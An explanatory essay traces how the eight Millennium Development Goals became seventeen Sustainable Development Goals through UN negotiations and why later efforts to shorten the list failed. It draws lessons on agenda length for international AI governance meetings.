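# From Eight Development Goals to Seventeen: Did a Longer List Cost Priority, and What Does It Mean for International AI Agendas?

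## What were the two sets of goals, and what would dilution mean?

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) were eight aims, mostly about poverty, health and schooling in developing countries, that the United Nations (UN) pursued from 2000 to 2015. The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are the seventeen aims that replaced them. They run from 2015 to 2030, apply to both rich and poor countries, and have 169 targets, while the MDGs never had more than 21. Critics say governments lost their sense of priority when they lengthened the list. Defenders answer that a small group drew up the short list and left out much that mattered.

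The case is relevant to AI governance because international meetings on AI must decide how much of their agendas to give to catastrophic risk (very large harm through misuse or loss of human control) alongside jobs, bias, access and many other concerns. If lengthening the development agenda weakened the items already on it, people who put catastrophic risk first have grounds to resist a longer AI agenda. If it did not, their effort may be misdirected.

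### Where the eight goals came from

The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *Official list of MDGs* (2015) gives the eight Millennium Development Goals in order: eradicate extreme poverty and hunger; achieve universal primary education; promote gender equality and empower women; reduce child mortality; improve maternal health; combat HIV/AIDS, malaria and other diseases; ensure environmental sustainability; and develop a global partnership for development. The last covered trade, aid, debt, medicines and technology, so it dealt mainly with what rich countries and companies should do.

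Hulme (2009), in *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, traces most of this content to UN conferences of the 1990s. At the World Summit for Children in 1990, governments set goals for child and maternal mortality, primary schooling, malnutrition and safe water. A 1992 nutrition conference in Rome set the aim of halving the number of hungry people. Meetings on population (Cairo, 1994), social development (Copenhagen, 1995) and women (Beijing, 1995) added reproductive health, poverty and women's empowerment. By 1996 the conferences had produced so many recommendations that Colin Bradford, who represented the United States among the aid donors, later wrote of "summit fatigue".

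The first short list came from donors. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of rich countries that give aid, was watching aid budgets shrink and wanted something that voters and politicians could grasp. Its staff compiled the summit declarations, the committee argued over what to keep, and in 1996 it published a handful of International Development Goals. The first was to halve the proportion of people in income poverty by 2015. That goal did not come from the summits, since governments in Copenhagen had agreed only that each country should set its own poverty target.

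In September 2000 the UN's member states unanimously approved the Millennium Declaration, a long statement on peace, rights, the environment and development. According to Hulme, UN officials handled the last disputes over its development promises by putting those meant for follow-up in a paragraph that began "We resolve further" and the rest in another that began "We also resolve". But youth employment, affordable medicines and access to new technology, which were all in the weaker paragraph, became MDG targets a year later, though without numbers attached.

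The list itself dates from 2001. Jan Vandemoortele, then at the UN Development Programme (UNDP), chaired the drafting group with Michael Doyle, an adviser to Secretary-General Kofi Annan. In *The MDG Story*, Vandemoortele (2011) recalls that public interest in the Declaration was fading and that the two men wanted to keep it from being forgotten. They gathered experts from the UN agencies, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD committee, who took about six months. The group copied targets word for word because UN staff had no authority to alter what governments had signed. With some exceptions, it chose targets that had agreed indicators and solid data, so it left out the quality of education, the affordability of water, good governance and human rights.

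McArthur (2016), in *The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals*, compared each target with the matching passage of the Declaration and largely confirmed this. He found one phrase, on reversing the loss of environmental resources, that the Declaration does not contain. The officials' main addition was a starting date of 1990 instead of 2000, which gave governments a head start by counting whatever the world had achieved in the 1990s.

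Mark Malloch Brown, who ran UNDP at the time, has claimed that he and several of Annan's staff "literally went into the proverbial windowless committee room and wrote the MDGs". Vandemoortele (2012), in *Advancing the global development agenda post-2015*, quotes the remark to show that many people claim credit for a success. Hulme places the turning point at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 2001, attended by more than 200 delegates, after which a task force from the World Bank, the IMF, UNDP and the OECD committee merged the donors' goals with those of the Declaration. The accounts differ on who deserves the credit, but in all of them international officials chose which of the governments' many promises to include. They published the list as a four-page annex to a report by Annan. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, "noted with appreciation" the report without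 mentioning the MDGs, and the US administration of the day questioned whether the goals had any formal status.

### Goals, targets and indicators

Both lists have three levels. A goal is a broad aim, a target is a specific result under it, and an indicator is a statistic that measures that result. Schooling shows how the levels fit together and how the two lists differ.

Under the MDGs, Goal 2 was universal primary education. Its single target, 2.A, was that by 2015 all boys and girls should be able to complete primary school. The first of its three indicators was the net enrolment ratio, the share of primary-age children who are in primary school. Under the SDGs, Goal 4 covers education at every age. Target 4.1, which *Realizing Agenda 2030* (Sethi, Custer and colleagues, 2017) reproduces in full, is that by 2030 all girls and boys complete free, equitable and good-quality primary and secondary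 education and learn something useful from it. Its main indicator is the share of pupils who reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics at three points in their schooling. The newer target therefore covers the quality of education, which Vandemoortele's group had left out for lack of data. It also has several requirements instead of one.

The levels also differ in political weight. McArthur stresses that governments had agreed to the MDG targets, while experts picked the indicators and kept revising them. No government had therefore made a promise about an issue that remained only as an indicator.

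The shorter list also grew, though it kept its eight goals. UN Statistics Division's *Goals, targets and indicators* (2005) lists 8 goals, 18 targets and 48 indicators in the original framework. At a UN summit in 2005, world leaders committed themselves to four further targets, which officials incorporated into the framework over the next two years, as UN Economic and Social Council's *Report of the Secretary-General on the indicators* (2007) describes. The number of targets rose only to 21 because three of the four were new (universal access to reproductive health, treatment for HIV/AIDS, and a slower loss of biodiversity) and the fourth was a revision of the existing target on youth employment. UN DESA's list as of January 2008 has 60 indicators. Targets had therefore increased by a sixth and indicators by a quarter.

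### What the seventeen goals add

Governments negotiated the SDGs themselves, in a UN working group open in practice to all of them. On 25 September 2015, the UN General Assembly adopted *Transforming our world* (2015), the resolution that contains the goals, without a vote. The table sets the two lists side by side, though the match is rough because several subjects moved between levels.

| MDGs, 2000 to 2015 | SDGs on the same subject, 2015 to 2030 |
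|---|---|
| 1 Poverty and hunger | 1 Poverty; 2 Hunger and farming |
| 2 Primary education | 4 Education |
| 3 Gender equality | 5 Gender equality |
| 4 Child mortality; 5 Maternal health; 6 HIV/AIDS, malaria and other diseases | 3 Health |
| 7 Environmental sustainability | 6 Water and sanitation; 11 Cities; 13 Climate; 14 Oceans; 15 Land and forests |
| 8 Global partnership | 17 Global partnership |
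| No goal of their own | 7 Energy; 8 Growth and jobs; 9 Industry and infrastructure; 10 Inequality; 12 Consumption and production; 16 Peace, justice and institutions |

The largest change, which the table does not show, is that the SDGs are universal, so Germany has to report on poverty and schooling just as Ghana does. Skiles, in *The Post-2015 Story So Far*, writes that the new agenda implies changes in the lives of all seven billion people, whereas the MDGs concerned the billion or so in absolute poverty. She also lists a commitment to reduce inequality within and among countries, another to peaceful societies and working institutions, and a firmer stance on the environment. The SDGs are also more ambitious on the subjects the MDGs already covered, and many targets now aim to eliminate problems that the MDGs aimed to cut by a half or two-thirds.

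At least on paper, the rearrangement gave some subjects more prominence and others less. Health had three goals out of eight and now has one out of seventeen. Climate change had no goal or target under the MDGs, only an indicator for carbon dioxide emissions, and now has its own goal.

The 169 targets are also of two kinds. Most describe results, while the rest are means-of-implementation targets, which cover finance, technology, trade or capacity. The UN marks 43 of these with letters in place of numbers, such as Target 4.a on building and upgrading schools. The 19 targets under Goal 17 are of the same kind, which brings the total to 62, or 37 per cent of all targets. That share is not much larger than in the MDGs, where six of the original 18 targets, a third, dealt with trade, debt, aid, medicines and similar matters.

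### Four claims in one complaint

"Priority was lost" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for the others.

Dilution may be a claim about attention. Ministers, officials and journalists have limited time, and an issue may get less of it as one of seventeen goals than as one of eight. Vandemoortele raised this concern when he objected to advocates who wanted an "MDG-plus" with their own subject added. He argued in 2011 that the goals were meant for politicians, teachers, preachers and journalists, who would find an overloaded list incomprehensible. To test the claim, researchers would have to examine speeches, news coverage and national plans.

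A second version of dilution concerns money. An issue's share of aid can fall while the sum it receives rises, so the choice of measure matters. Sethi and colleagues, at the research lab AidData, illustrate their method of counting aid with a $100 project that supplies schools and hospitals. They assign $50 to a health target and split the $50 for schools equally between two education targets. Under this method, a list with more targets will tend to show less money per target even if donors change nothing. The fair comparison is therefore between whole subjects, such as aid for basic health before and after 2015.

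Dilution may also mean that the targets became vaguer. MDG Target 4.A was to cut the death rate of children under five by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015, which could be checked against mortality figures. In the SDGs, by contrast, the UN General Assembly undertook to "substantially reduce" deaths and illness from chemicals and pollution (Target 3.9) and to strengthen the application of the tobacco convention in all countries "as appropriate" (Target 3.a). Neither target includes a number for judging whether a government has complied. But some MDG targets were vague too. By McArthur's count, only 10 of the original 18 were quantitative, and the seven under Goal 8 had neither numbers nor explicit deadlines. Comparing the most precise MDG targets with the vaguest SDG ones is therefore weak evidence that the targets became vaguer overall.

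The last claim is that a longer list gives governments more freedom to choose among the goals, which is called selective implementation or cherry-picking. A government that has signed up to seventeen goals can always point to one on which it is doing well, while pursuing what it already favoured and neglecting the rest. The governments that adopted the SDGs tried to rule this out by describing the goals as "integrated and indivisible", in a passage quoted on UNDP's *Transforming our world* page. But cherry-picking does not require a long list. McArthur recalls that between 2001 and 2005, US officials would commonly say that their country supported Millennium Development Goals 1 through 7 but not Goal 8.

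All four are forms or consequences of dilution, in which an issue stays on the agenda but gets less attention, money or precision because others have joined it. In displacement, by contrast, the issue drops off the agenda or ends up at its margin. Refusing to add an issue to a list displaces it, but adding it may dilute the issues already there. Steven Sinding, who headed the International Planned Parenthood Federation, described displacement from the perspective of those left out: "If you're not an MDG, you're not on the agenda."

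He was speaking for reproductive health, the field that most clearly suffered this. Governments had endorsed universal access to reproductive health in Cairo in 1994, and donors had included it in their goals in 1996. In Hulme's account, the Vatican, a few conservative Islamic states and Christian groups in North America then kept it out of the draft that Annan published in April 2000, and it stayed out of the Declaration and the 2001 list. Vandemoortele disputes part of this, pointing out that his group could not have removed reproductive health because it was not in the Declaration they were copying from. The subject was still missing, though, while maternal mortality, which many of the same advocates cared about, had its own goal. Reproductive health returned only when the list grew after the 2005 summit, when Target 5.B was one of three additions.

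## How did eight goals become seventeen goals and 169 targets?

The governments that adopted 169 targets originally intended to write a short list. At the UN Conference on Sustainable Development (Rio+20), held in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, they agreed to draft a set of Sustainable Development Goals. The outcome document, the United Nations' *The future we want* (2012), states that the goals should be "concise and easy to communicate, limited in number", but doesn't specify a number. The governments also wanted the goals to apply to every country and to balance the economic, social and environmental sides of development, which was hard to do in a short list.

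The main dispute in Rio was over who would draft the goals. Khan (2016), in *The SDG Story*, describes it from the perspective of the Group of 77 (G77), the bloc of more than 100 developing countries for which he was spokesman. Rich countries wanted the Secretary-General to draw up the goals, citing the MDGs, which UN officials had produced, as a precedent. They feared that the General Assembly would give a veto to diplomats in New York who knew little about conditions on the ground. The G77 would not accept a list written by the Secretary-General's appointees. The European Union was willing to consider a small group of government nominees if the conference chose the themes in advance and the new list kept the existing eight goals and had no more than twelve in total.

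That compromise collapsed a week before the conference opened, when the British prime minister, David Cameron, announced that the Secretary-General would convene a High-level Panel on the same subject, with Cameron as one of its three chairs. Some G77 members suspected that Khan had known beforehand. The bloc hardened its position and insisted that the conference settle only the procedure, not the themes. Khan believes the outcome vindicated the G77, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account explains why governments called for a limited number of goals but handed the job to a working group without setting a maximum number or a list of subjects.

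Member states already had many subjects in mind. Later in 2012 the UN sent them a questionnaire about the new goals. The United Nations' *Initial input of the Secretary-General to the Open Working Group* (2012) summarises the replies and is dated 17 December, three months before the working group first met. The replies covered 63 countries, about a third of the membership, and named 31 priority areas. Food security, water, energy and education came up most often, and tourism was among the least common. The list includes nearly everything in the eventual seventeen goals. The main exception is industrialisation, which became part of Goal 9. One government warned that an overloaded agenda would lose the specificity that had made the MDGs useful.

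### Thirty seats for seventy countries

The General Assembly gave the Open Working Group 30 seats, and in January 2013 it let countries share them. Six countries had their own seats, nine pairs and fourteen trios each shared one, and Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia shared another, so the group had 70 members. Khan says he persuaded the Asian countries to rotate their seats and that the other regions then copied the idea. Some countries that shared a seat had little in common, such as Japan, Iran and Nepal. Japan's delegate remarked at the end that the three did not coordinate their policies but did have "cooperation and friendship".

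The Open Working Group (OWG) was not really limited even to 70 members. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation, sent reporters to the sessions, and its *11th Session of the UN General Assembly’s (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014) records an argument about who belonged to the group. South Africa's delegate wanted the 30 members to take charge. Macharia Kamau of Kenya, who chaired the group with Csaba Kőrösi of Hungary, answered that Saudi Arabia had spoken of 70 members and others of all 193 UN states. A month later, Kamau called the group "a group of 193 nations".

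For almost a year the co-chairs kept the group from negotiating. According to IISD's *13th Session of the UN General Assembly’s (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014), they asked governments to learn about the issues first, and held eight "stocktaking" sessions between March 2013 and February 2014. Governments discussed more than 58 issues and heard from 80 experts. One three-day session in June 2013 covered employment, social protection, youth, education, culture, health and population. IISD's reporters thought the year left delegates much better informed, and they credited the co-chairs' reluctance to negotiate word by word for keeping later discussions on substance. But the method was poorly suited to producing a short list, because each subject had its turn, with experts to explain why it mattered, and delegates did not have to rank the subjects against one another.

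### The count at each stage

The co-chairs began to turn these discussions into a list in February 2014. The figures below come from IISD's reports, which vary slightly. For example, IISD (2014) counted 140 targets in the April document in its preview of the May session, while the later reports give about 150.

| Date in 2014 | Stage | Goals or "focus areas" | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | First list of focus areas | 19 | – |
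| 31 March to 4 April | Proposals at the tenth session | – | Over 300 |
| 18 April | Working document | 16 | About 150 |
| 2 June | First full draft | 17 | 212 |
| 30 June | Revised draft | 17 | 147 |
| 19 July | Final proposal | 17 | 169 |

The number of goals hardly changed. In April the co-chairs cut nineteen areas to sixteen, partly by folding inequality into poverty and merging infrastructure with another area. At the group's May meeting, Tanzania regretted both mergers and the G77 asked for inequality to be a separate area again. Kamau agreed at the end of the week, which brought the total to seventeen.

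At the same meeting he said that peaceful societies and the rule of law would stay in the draft because governments were divided over whether to include anything on them. Climate change stayed too, although some supporters of a separate goal had offered to give it up if the rest of the list met their concerns. Keeping disputed subjects in the draft meant that opponents could remove one only if its supporters also abandoned it, and few supporters had a reason to.

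The group kept the nineteen areas from February in some form, and the proposals it rejected were mostly later ones. Belarus wanted a goal on families, Austria one on children, Cuba goals on culture and on population, and Uruguay one on non-discrimination, but none of these became a goal.

The number of targets rose and fell much more than the number of goals. Delegates at the tenth session proposed so many targets that the co-chairs needed 162 pages to compile them. The April document reduced these to about 150. In May, many governments read out their lists again because they thought this was their last chance to get their wishes into the text, and the draft of 2 June had 212 targets. Kamau promised a "tighter" document. By then, delegates had suggested merging overlapping targets, such as two on access to water and sanitation, and turning others into indicators. On 30 June, the co-chairs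 reduced the total to 147. This consisted of 107 targets and another 40 on means of implementation, according to IISD's news report on that draft (IISD, 2014).

In the last three weeks of the talks, the list grew again, by 22 targets. One of the additions was a target on access to sexual and reproductive health care. Sengupta, Muchhala and Alas (2014) report in *Conflict zones in the SDG negotiations* that the co-chairs removed it from the health goal on 30 June and brought it back in July. They followed the talks for the Third World Network, an organisation sympathetic to the G77.

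Drafting shortened the list to 169 targets, little more than half of what delegates had proposed in the spring. But the final total was higher than the totals in April and on 30 June, and after the tenth session the co-chairs never had a draft with fewer than about 140 targets.

### Did public consultation lengthen the list?

While the working group met, the UN also asked many other people what the new goals should be. An obvious explanation for the long list is that the UN consulted too many people.

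The High-level Panel reported first, in May 2013. Cameron and the presidents of Indonesia and Liberia chaired it, and its members came from governments, business and civil society. The title of its report named two aims, ending poverty and transforming economies. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a network of scientists and development specialists, also produced a report. The UN held national consultations and eleven thematic ones, and ran a public survey, MY World, which over 7 million people had answered by March 2015. Skiles lists most of these contributions but calls them, in many ways, "a sideshow" to the working group.

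The timing supports that judgement. Governments had named their 31 areas before the Panel or SDSN reported. The 7 million figure for MY World dates from eight months after the working group finished, so some of those answers may have come too late to influence the group.

The experts did not ask for a long list either. SDSN and its best-known member, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, called for ten goals, which IISD's *12th Session of the UN General Assembly's (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014) likens to ten commandments. In the United Nations' *Realizing the future we want for all* (2012), specialists from more than 50 UN bodies and other international organisations called for a broader agenda than the MDGs, with four parts: social development, economic development, the environment, and peace and security. But they wanted clear goals that were easy to communicate. They treated fair trade, finance, access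 to technology and good governance as "enablers" that would guide policy, separate from the end goals. UN agencies therefore helped to widen the range of subjects, peace in particular, but the length of the final list goes against their advice.

Interest groups, by contrast, were present at the negotiations. The UN recognises nine "Major Groups", among them women, farmers and business, and in June the co-chairs met civil society each morning before the sessions. The 300 or more targets from the tenth session came from both Major Groups and governments, and IISD's total does not separate the two. After the May session, UN staff compiled another document of every new target and amendment that outside organisations wanted, and credited each one to the group behind it (IISD, 2014).

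Most of these organisations asked for additions. Their reactions to the draft of 30 June, for which the co-chairs had just cut 65 targets, illustrate the pressure. Nutrition campaigners wanted to restore the earlier, stronger wording of the hunger goal. The head of Stakeholder Forum, an organisation that promotes public participation in UN talks, proposed targets on zero-carbon housing and the carbon footprint of transport. Saferworld, which works on preventing conflict, praised the co-chairs for consolidating the targets but also suggested ten of its own on peace, governance and international cooperation. Beyond 2015, a coalition of campaigners, said that the support of much of civil society depended on keeping the separate goal on inequality.

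Still, an organisation could get nothing into the text without governments behind it. Kamau told civil society groups at the last session that this was an intergovernmental process and that they must "respect the sanctity of this room". Sometimes even the support of many governments was not enough. Women's groups wanted targets on sexual and reproductive rights and on sexuality education, and in July South Africa spoke for 58 governments that supported three such targets. Other governments said that their laws did not recognise these rights or that sexuality education did not suit their cultures. Sengupta and colleagues found that neither sexual rights nor sexuality education appeared in any draft. The final list included reproductive rights under the goal on gender equality, but only with a reference to what governments had agreed at earlier conferences.

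The inequality goal shows how hard it is to assign credit. Campaigners fought for it in July, but the G77 had asked for it in May and the co-chairs had put it in the draft of 2 June. The campaigners may have helped to save it, and some may well have persuaded governments to ask for it in the first place. But governments were asking for a wide agenda before most of the consultation took place, and outsiders added to that demand.

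### The price of agreement

The 62 means-of-implementation targets are the clearest case of the list growing through bargaining. Developing countries had wanted them from the start. Sengupta and Muchhala (2014), in *SDGs*, recall that the working group's first programme omitted the subject and that the co-chairs added it to the sixth session because developing countries insisted.

An old grievance lay behind this. At the Earth Summit of 1992, also in Rio, developing countries had agreed to pursue development that was less harmful to the environment, and richer countries had agreed to help them with money, technology and training. Developing countries felt that both this help and the help promised under the eighth MDG, on global partnership, had fallen short. They now argued that they could not commit to new goals without knowing how they would pay for them. Some hinted that they would reject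 the whole list if it did not address funding.

Rich countries objected to putting partnership targets under every other goal, though not to having a goal on partnership. Many wanted to leave funding to a separate conference on development finance, due in July 2015. Some also asked why, if the goals were universal, certain targets should place duties on only one group of countries.

The G77 wanted a separate goal on the means of implementation, such as finance and trade, as well as specific implementation targets under each of the other goals. It won both in stages. The April document had no implementation targets tied to particular goals. On 2 June the co-chairs added them, but put them all in Goal 17 and dropped the broader targets on trade and finance that had been there. The G77 refused to choose between the two sets. On 30 June the co-chairs restored the broader targets, 17 in all, and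 moved the specific ones to the goals they served. Every goal in the final list has implementation targets, though according to IISD they were more limited than developing countries had first requested. Britain, also speaking for Australia and the Netherlands, complained at the close that the targets were unbalanced, but accepted them.

This arrangement adds to the number of targets, because promises to help with schools, medicines and fisheries each need a separate entry under their own goal, where a single goal on partnership might have dealt with them together. It may also account for most of the growth in July, although IISD's figures leave some doubt. By those figures, the draft of 30 June had 40 targets on means of implementation and 107 others. If the 40 include the 17 targets under Goal 17, then all 22 targets added in July were about means of implementation, since the final list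 also had 107 others. If the 17 are among the 107, then only five of the 22 were.

Targets on means of implementation explain less of the growth from the MDGs to the SDGs than one might expect, because their share of all targets barely rose. If the G77 had dropped its demand for them, governments would still have had sixteen goals and 107 targets, five times as many as the MDGs ever had.

Much of the rest came from bargains over subjects that some governments cared about and others distrusted. A sizeable number of developing countries wanted no goal on peace and the rule of law. They argued that the subject belonged to the Security Council and that a goal could give outsiders an excuse to interfere in their politics. The European Union and others wanted two goals. The group settled on one, after arguing about it more than any other goal in the last reading, and dropped "rule of law" from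 the title. On climate change, many developing countries said a goal would prejudge the separate UN climate negotiations, which were due to produce an agreement in 2015. Others, for whom warming threatened every other goal, insisted on one. The goal survived with a note that the climate convention was the main forum for such talks. Rich countries had resisted a goal on consumption and production, which would place as much of a burden on them as on poor countries.

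In all three cases governments kept the goal and changed its wording. They did the same with individual targets. The draft of 2 June called for sustainable products to make up a larger share of government purchasing, through competitive and transparent procedures. Sengupta and colleagues report that developing countries, which often used public contracts to support small firms and women producers, saw this as an attempt to open those contracts to Western companies. By July the target was to promote sustainable purchasing "in accordance with national policies and priorities". Both sides could accept that wording, and the target stayed on the list.

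The last reading began at noon on Friday 18 July and went on until 3:45 the next morning. When the group reconvened to adopt the text, one delegate after another complained about some part of it. Nigeria wanted to delete part of the target on reproductive rights. Kamau refused to reopen it, and called the text "a delicate balance that could very easily unravel". Several governments that disliked parts of the document said much the same, since each might lose something it wanted if the text were reopened. The group adopted the text by acclamation at 1:20 in the afternoon.

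The working group's text was formally only a proposal, to be followed by another year of talks on the wider development agenda. According to Skiles, many outsiders and some governments had been saving their efforts for that year because they expected the real bargaining over goals to begin as the 2015 summit approached. They found that much of the UN membership considered the goals settled. The G77 argued against renegotiating the text, and the agenda that the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2015 still had seventeen goals and 169 targets.

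## Why did attempts to shorten the list fail?

Britain and Japan thought the list was too long. Between September 2014 and May 2015, British ministers, the UN Secretary-General and the diplomats chairing the talks each tried to shorten, regroup or correct it, but it still had seventeen goals and 169 targets at the end. A likely reason is that a government with a favourite goal would lose a lot if that goal were dropped but gain only a little from a shorter list.

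### The arithmetic of adding a goal

Suppose 17 delegations each want one goal on the list. A delegation gains 10 points if its own goal is included, but every goal on the list takes 1 point from every delegation in lost focus. Adding its own goal therefore always leaves a delegation 9 points better off, while the other 16 lose a point each. Once all 17 have added their goals, each has gained 10 points and lost 17, which leaves it 7 points worse off than if there were no list.

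If each delegation loses 0.5 per goal instead of 1, it has the same reason to add goals but comes out ahead, gaining 10 and losing 8.5 for a net gain of 1.5. Delegations break even when the loss per goal is just under 0.6. The theory therefore explains why a list grows, but it cannot show that a long list is bad unless someone measures the lost focus.

The example also explains why a list is hard to cut, even when it is too long. The table gives each delegation's score for lists of different lengths.

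| Goals on the list | Cost of 1: delegations with a goal | Cost of 1: delegations without | Cost of 0.5: delegations with a goal | Cost of 0.5: delegations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | −7 | none | +1.5 | none |
| 12 | −2 | −12 | +4 | −6 |
| 9 | +1 | −9 | +5.5 | −4.5 |

If each listed goal lowers every delegation's payoff by 1, cutting the list from seventeen goals to twelve would help the twelve delegations that kept their goals and lower the other five from minus 7 to minus 12. Under consensus, any of those five can block the cut. A delegation will not give up its goal on its own either, because that would lower its payoff to minus 16.

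In legislatures, political scientists call this pattern vote trading, or logrolling. Members who want a bridge or a harbour for their own districts support one another's projects. Theorists had expected a bare majority to fund projects only in its own districts and make the others help pay. Yet studies of real legislatures found coalitions that included everyone or nearly everyone, which is called universalism. In *A rational choice perspective on congressional norms*, Weingast (1979) offered a model to explain this. Each project benefits one district and all districts share the cost equally, so a legislator outside the majority pays and gets nothing. Legislators who can't be sure of being in the majority therefore do better, on average, if everyone's project goes through.

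The invented example gives the same result when the cost is 0.5. If a bare majority of nine adopted only its own goals, the average score across all seventeen delegations would be about 0.8, compared with 1.5 for the full list. But Weingast assumed that each project was worth more than its total cost. That assumption fails at a cost of 1, and the nine-goal list then has the better average, at minus 3.7 compared with minus 7 for the full list. Delegations might then prefer a short list in principle, but they would still struggle to agree on one by consensus.

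In a review of later research, Evans (2011) defines pork-barrel projects as separate benefits for particular places, paid for by taxpayers in general and with little policy connection to one another. The SDGs match that definition only loosely. Many governments wanted the goal on education, and some opposed the goal on peace for reasons unrelated to the length of the list. A longer list also takes attention from each goal rather than money from taxpayers, which may have made the loss even easier for delegates to ignore.

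### "Tweetable"

At the Open Working Group's closing session on 19 July 2014, only Japan's delegate complained about the length of the list, according to IISD's Earth Negotiations Bulletin. He said the group had not produced goals and targets that were concise, easy to communicate and "tweetable". He also had concerns about the goals on climate change and peace, but he did not ask the group to remove either, and he supported the co-chairs' wish to move on.

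Other delegates regretted what the list left out. Cuba's delegate still wanted separate goals on culture and on population. Uruguay's delegate still wanted a goal on non-discrimination, but accepted the outcome because Uruguay had invested so much in the talks. The G77 regretted that there was no target on foreign occupation. Benin's delegate, speaking for the least developed countries, defended the number of goals because it allowed the group to highlight the major challenges facing the world. India's delegate drew applause when he proposed, with a smile, one more target that would encourage delegates to shorten their speeches and provide "enhanced capacity building to developing countries".

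Several governments wanted deletions, but only of individual targets or phrases, above all the reference to reproductive rights. The prospect of retaliation held them back. The European Union's delegate warned that if some governments reopened the text, the EU would want to do the same. Sengupta and colleagues interpreted similar remarks from rich countries as a "veiled threat" to developing countries that wanted the target on foreign occupation. They presumed that reopening the text would put the goal on consumption and production, or the means-of-implementation targets, at risk. Trinidad and Tobago's delegate, speaking for the Caribbean states, said that reopening the text would "guarantee" that the group's work had been for nothing. Liechtenstein's delegate, who was unhappy with the wording on gender and the rule of law, suggested that members accept the text and put their reservations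 on record.

In the invented example, a delegation can propose a cut without endangering its own goal. Delegates in New York could not count on that, because one deletion might have led to others. Sengupta and colleagues thought that fear of losing more had probably kept some governments quiet, and that other governments were probably planning to reopen the text in 2015.

### Ten goals, or twelve

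The British government was the most open about wanting fewer goals, but the list already had some formal standing by the time Britain campaigned for a shorter one. On 10 September 2014, the General Assembly decided that the working group's proposal would be the "main basis" for the new goals, although governments would also consider other contributions.

Later that month, Cameron told an anti-corruption event that there should be no more than twelve goals (*I passionately believe that the new goals need to be simple, inspiring*). He said seventeen were too many to communicate, to inspire people or to guide priorities, and could end up "sitting on a bookshelf gathering dust". He wanted the targets cut by at least as large a proportion, according to PassBlue's *Can Good Governance Become a Global Development Goal* (2014). But he did not name a goal to remove, and he insisted on a specific goal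 on honest and responsive government, part of the subject that had divided the working group most in its last days.

Others besides Cameron wanted a shorter list that still included their own priorities. In Oxfam America's *Getting to less*, a campaigner who had heard him in New York weighed the case for fewer goals. The campaigner wanted the final list to keep the MDGs' main poverty goals and to deal directly with extreme inequality and climate change.

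In October Justine Greening, Britain's international development secretary, gave a lower number. The Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014) records her telling MPs that Cameron would ideally like ten goals, and that if everything was a priority, nothing would get prioritised. When the committee's chair asked which goals she would remove, she replied that the government had not said any particular goal should disappear.

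She argued for merging some of the goals. Under the MDGs, she said, the environment had its own goal, and people pursuing the other goals had paid it too little attention. She wanted sustainability to run through the whole list. Caroline Lucas, a Green MP, agreed but also wanted a separate climate goal. Lucas said dropping it would send a bad signal before the 2015 Paris climate conference, and she asked for an assurance that it would not simply vanish.

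By December ministers had stopped saying how many goals they wanted. The Environmental Audit Committee questioned two junior ministers on 2 December. Dan Rogerson, from the environment department, said that insisting on a particular number was not necessarily helpful in a negotiation. Amber Rudd, from the climate department, hoped that at least one goal would mention climate change by name. She wanted the Open Working Group to decide whether climate change should have its own goal, although the group had finished its work in July.

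Two weeks later the Environmental Audit Committee, in *Don't risk undermining sustainable development goals Government warned* (2014), urged the government to respect the seventeen goals and publicly support a separate climate goal. The MPs feared that a shorter list would weaken the international focus on the environment. British ministers thus met resistance in their own parliament before they had proposed any cuts. They also met it abroad. Greening had told the committee that African countries supported Britain's approach, but in March 2015 the African Group opposed any rearrangement of the goals.

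### Six headings for seventeen goals

The next attempt was to group the goals, which did not require anyone to give one up. The General Assembly had asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon for a report bringing together all the proposals for the new agenda by the end of 2014. Skiles writes that Ban's team came under considerable pressure to use the report to open the way to revising the goals and targets. Other governments made it clear that Ban had no mandate to undo their work.

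Ban proposed a compromise. In the United Nations' *The road to dignity by 2030* (2014), he welcomed the working group's list but reminded governments that they had asked in Rio for something concise. He mentioned the possibility of "maintaining the 17 goals and rearranging them", and proposed six "essential elements" to help present them: dignity, people, prosperity, planet, justice and partnership. For example, "dignity" covered poverty and inequality, and "people" covered health, education and the inclusion of women and children. IISD reported that his adviser Amina Mohammed told reporters the following January that governments should consider the six as a whole, and that Ban meant them to inspire agreement on an agenda that people could communicate.

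Some governments liked the idea of grouping the goals under broader elements. At the talks in March 2015, Poland's delegate called the elements a useful communication tool. But South Africa's delegate, speaking for the G77, opposed any "repackaging or clustering" of the goals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Session of the Post-2015 Intergovernmental Negotiations* (2015). The Maldives' delegate, speaking for small island states, warned that rearranging the goals could change the visibility and importance of some of them. These states preferred to keep oceans as one of seventeen goals rather than include them under a heading called "planet".

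Iceland's delegate asked for an addition even to the list of six, wanting it to reflect gender equality so that women would no longer be "kept in the shadows". Gender equality had its own goal among the seventeen but appeared only in the explanation under Ban's headings. Its supporters therefore had something to lose from the grouping, even though no goal would disappear.

Skiles found that by May governments had not dismissed the six elements, but that the elements had had little effect on the negotiations. Part of the idea survived in the resolution that the General Assembly adopted in September, which opens with five similar headings (people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnership) and then lists all seventeen goals.

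### The technical revision of 2015

The last attempt to change the targets met strong opposition even though it was not meant to shorten the list. On 23 March 2015 the two diplomats running the talks, Kamau and David Donoghue of Ireland, circulated new wording for 19 of the 169 targets. They wanted to fill in some percentages that the working group had left as "x", and to ensure that no target fell below what governments had already promised in other agreements.

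The G77, speaking for 134 countries, replied that it "firmly rejects" any attempt to reopen the list through "so-called 'technical proofing'" (Sengupta, 2015, *Sustainable Development Goals and Targets should not be re-opened, says South*). Colombia's delegate did not want national leaders to adopt a text with blanks in it, but she feared that even the smallest opening would lead countries to change or eliminate other targets. Nigeria's delegate predicted "an endless process", and Viet Nam's compared the list to a diamond that polishing might damage.

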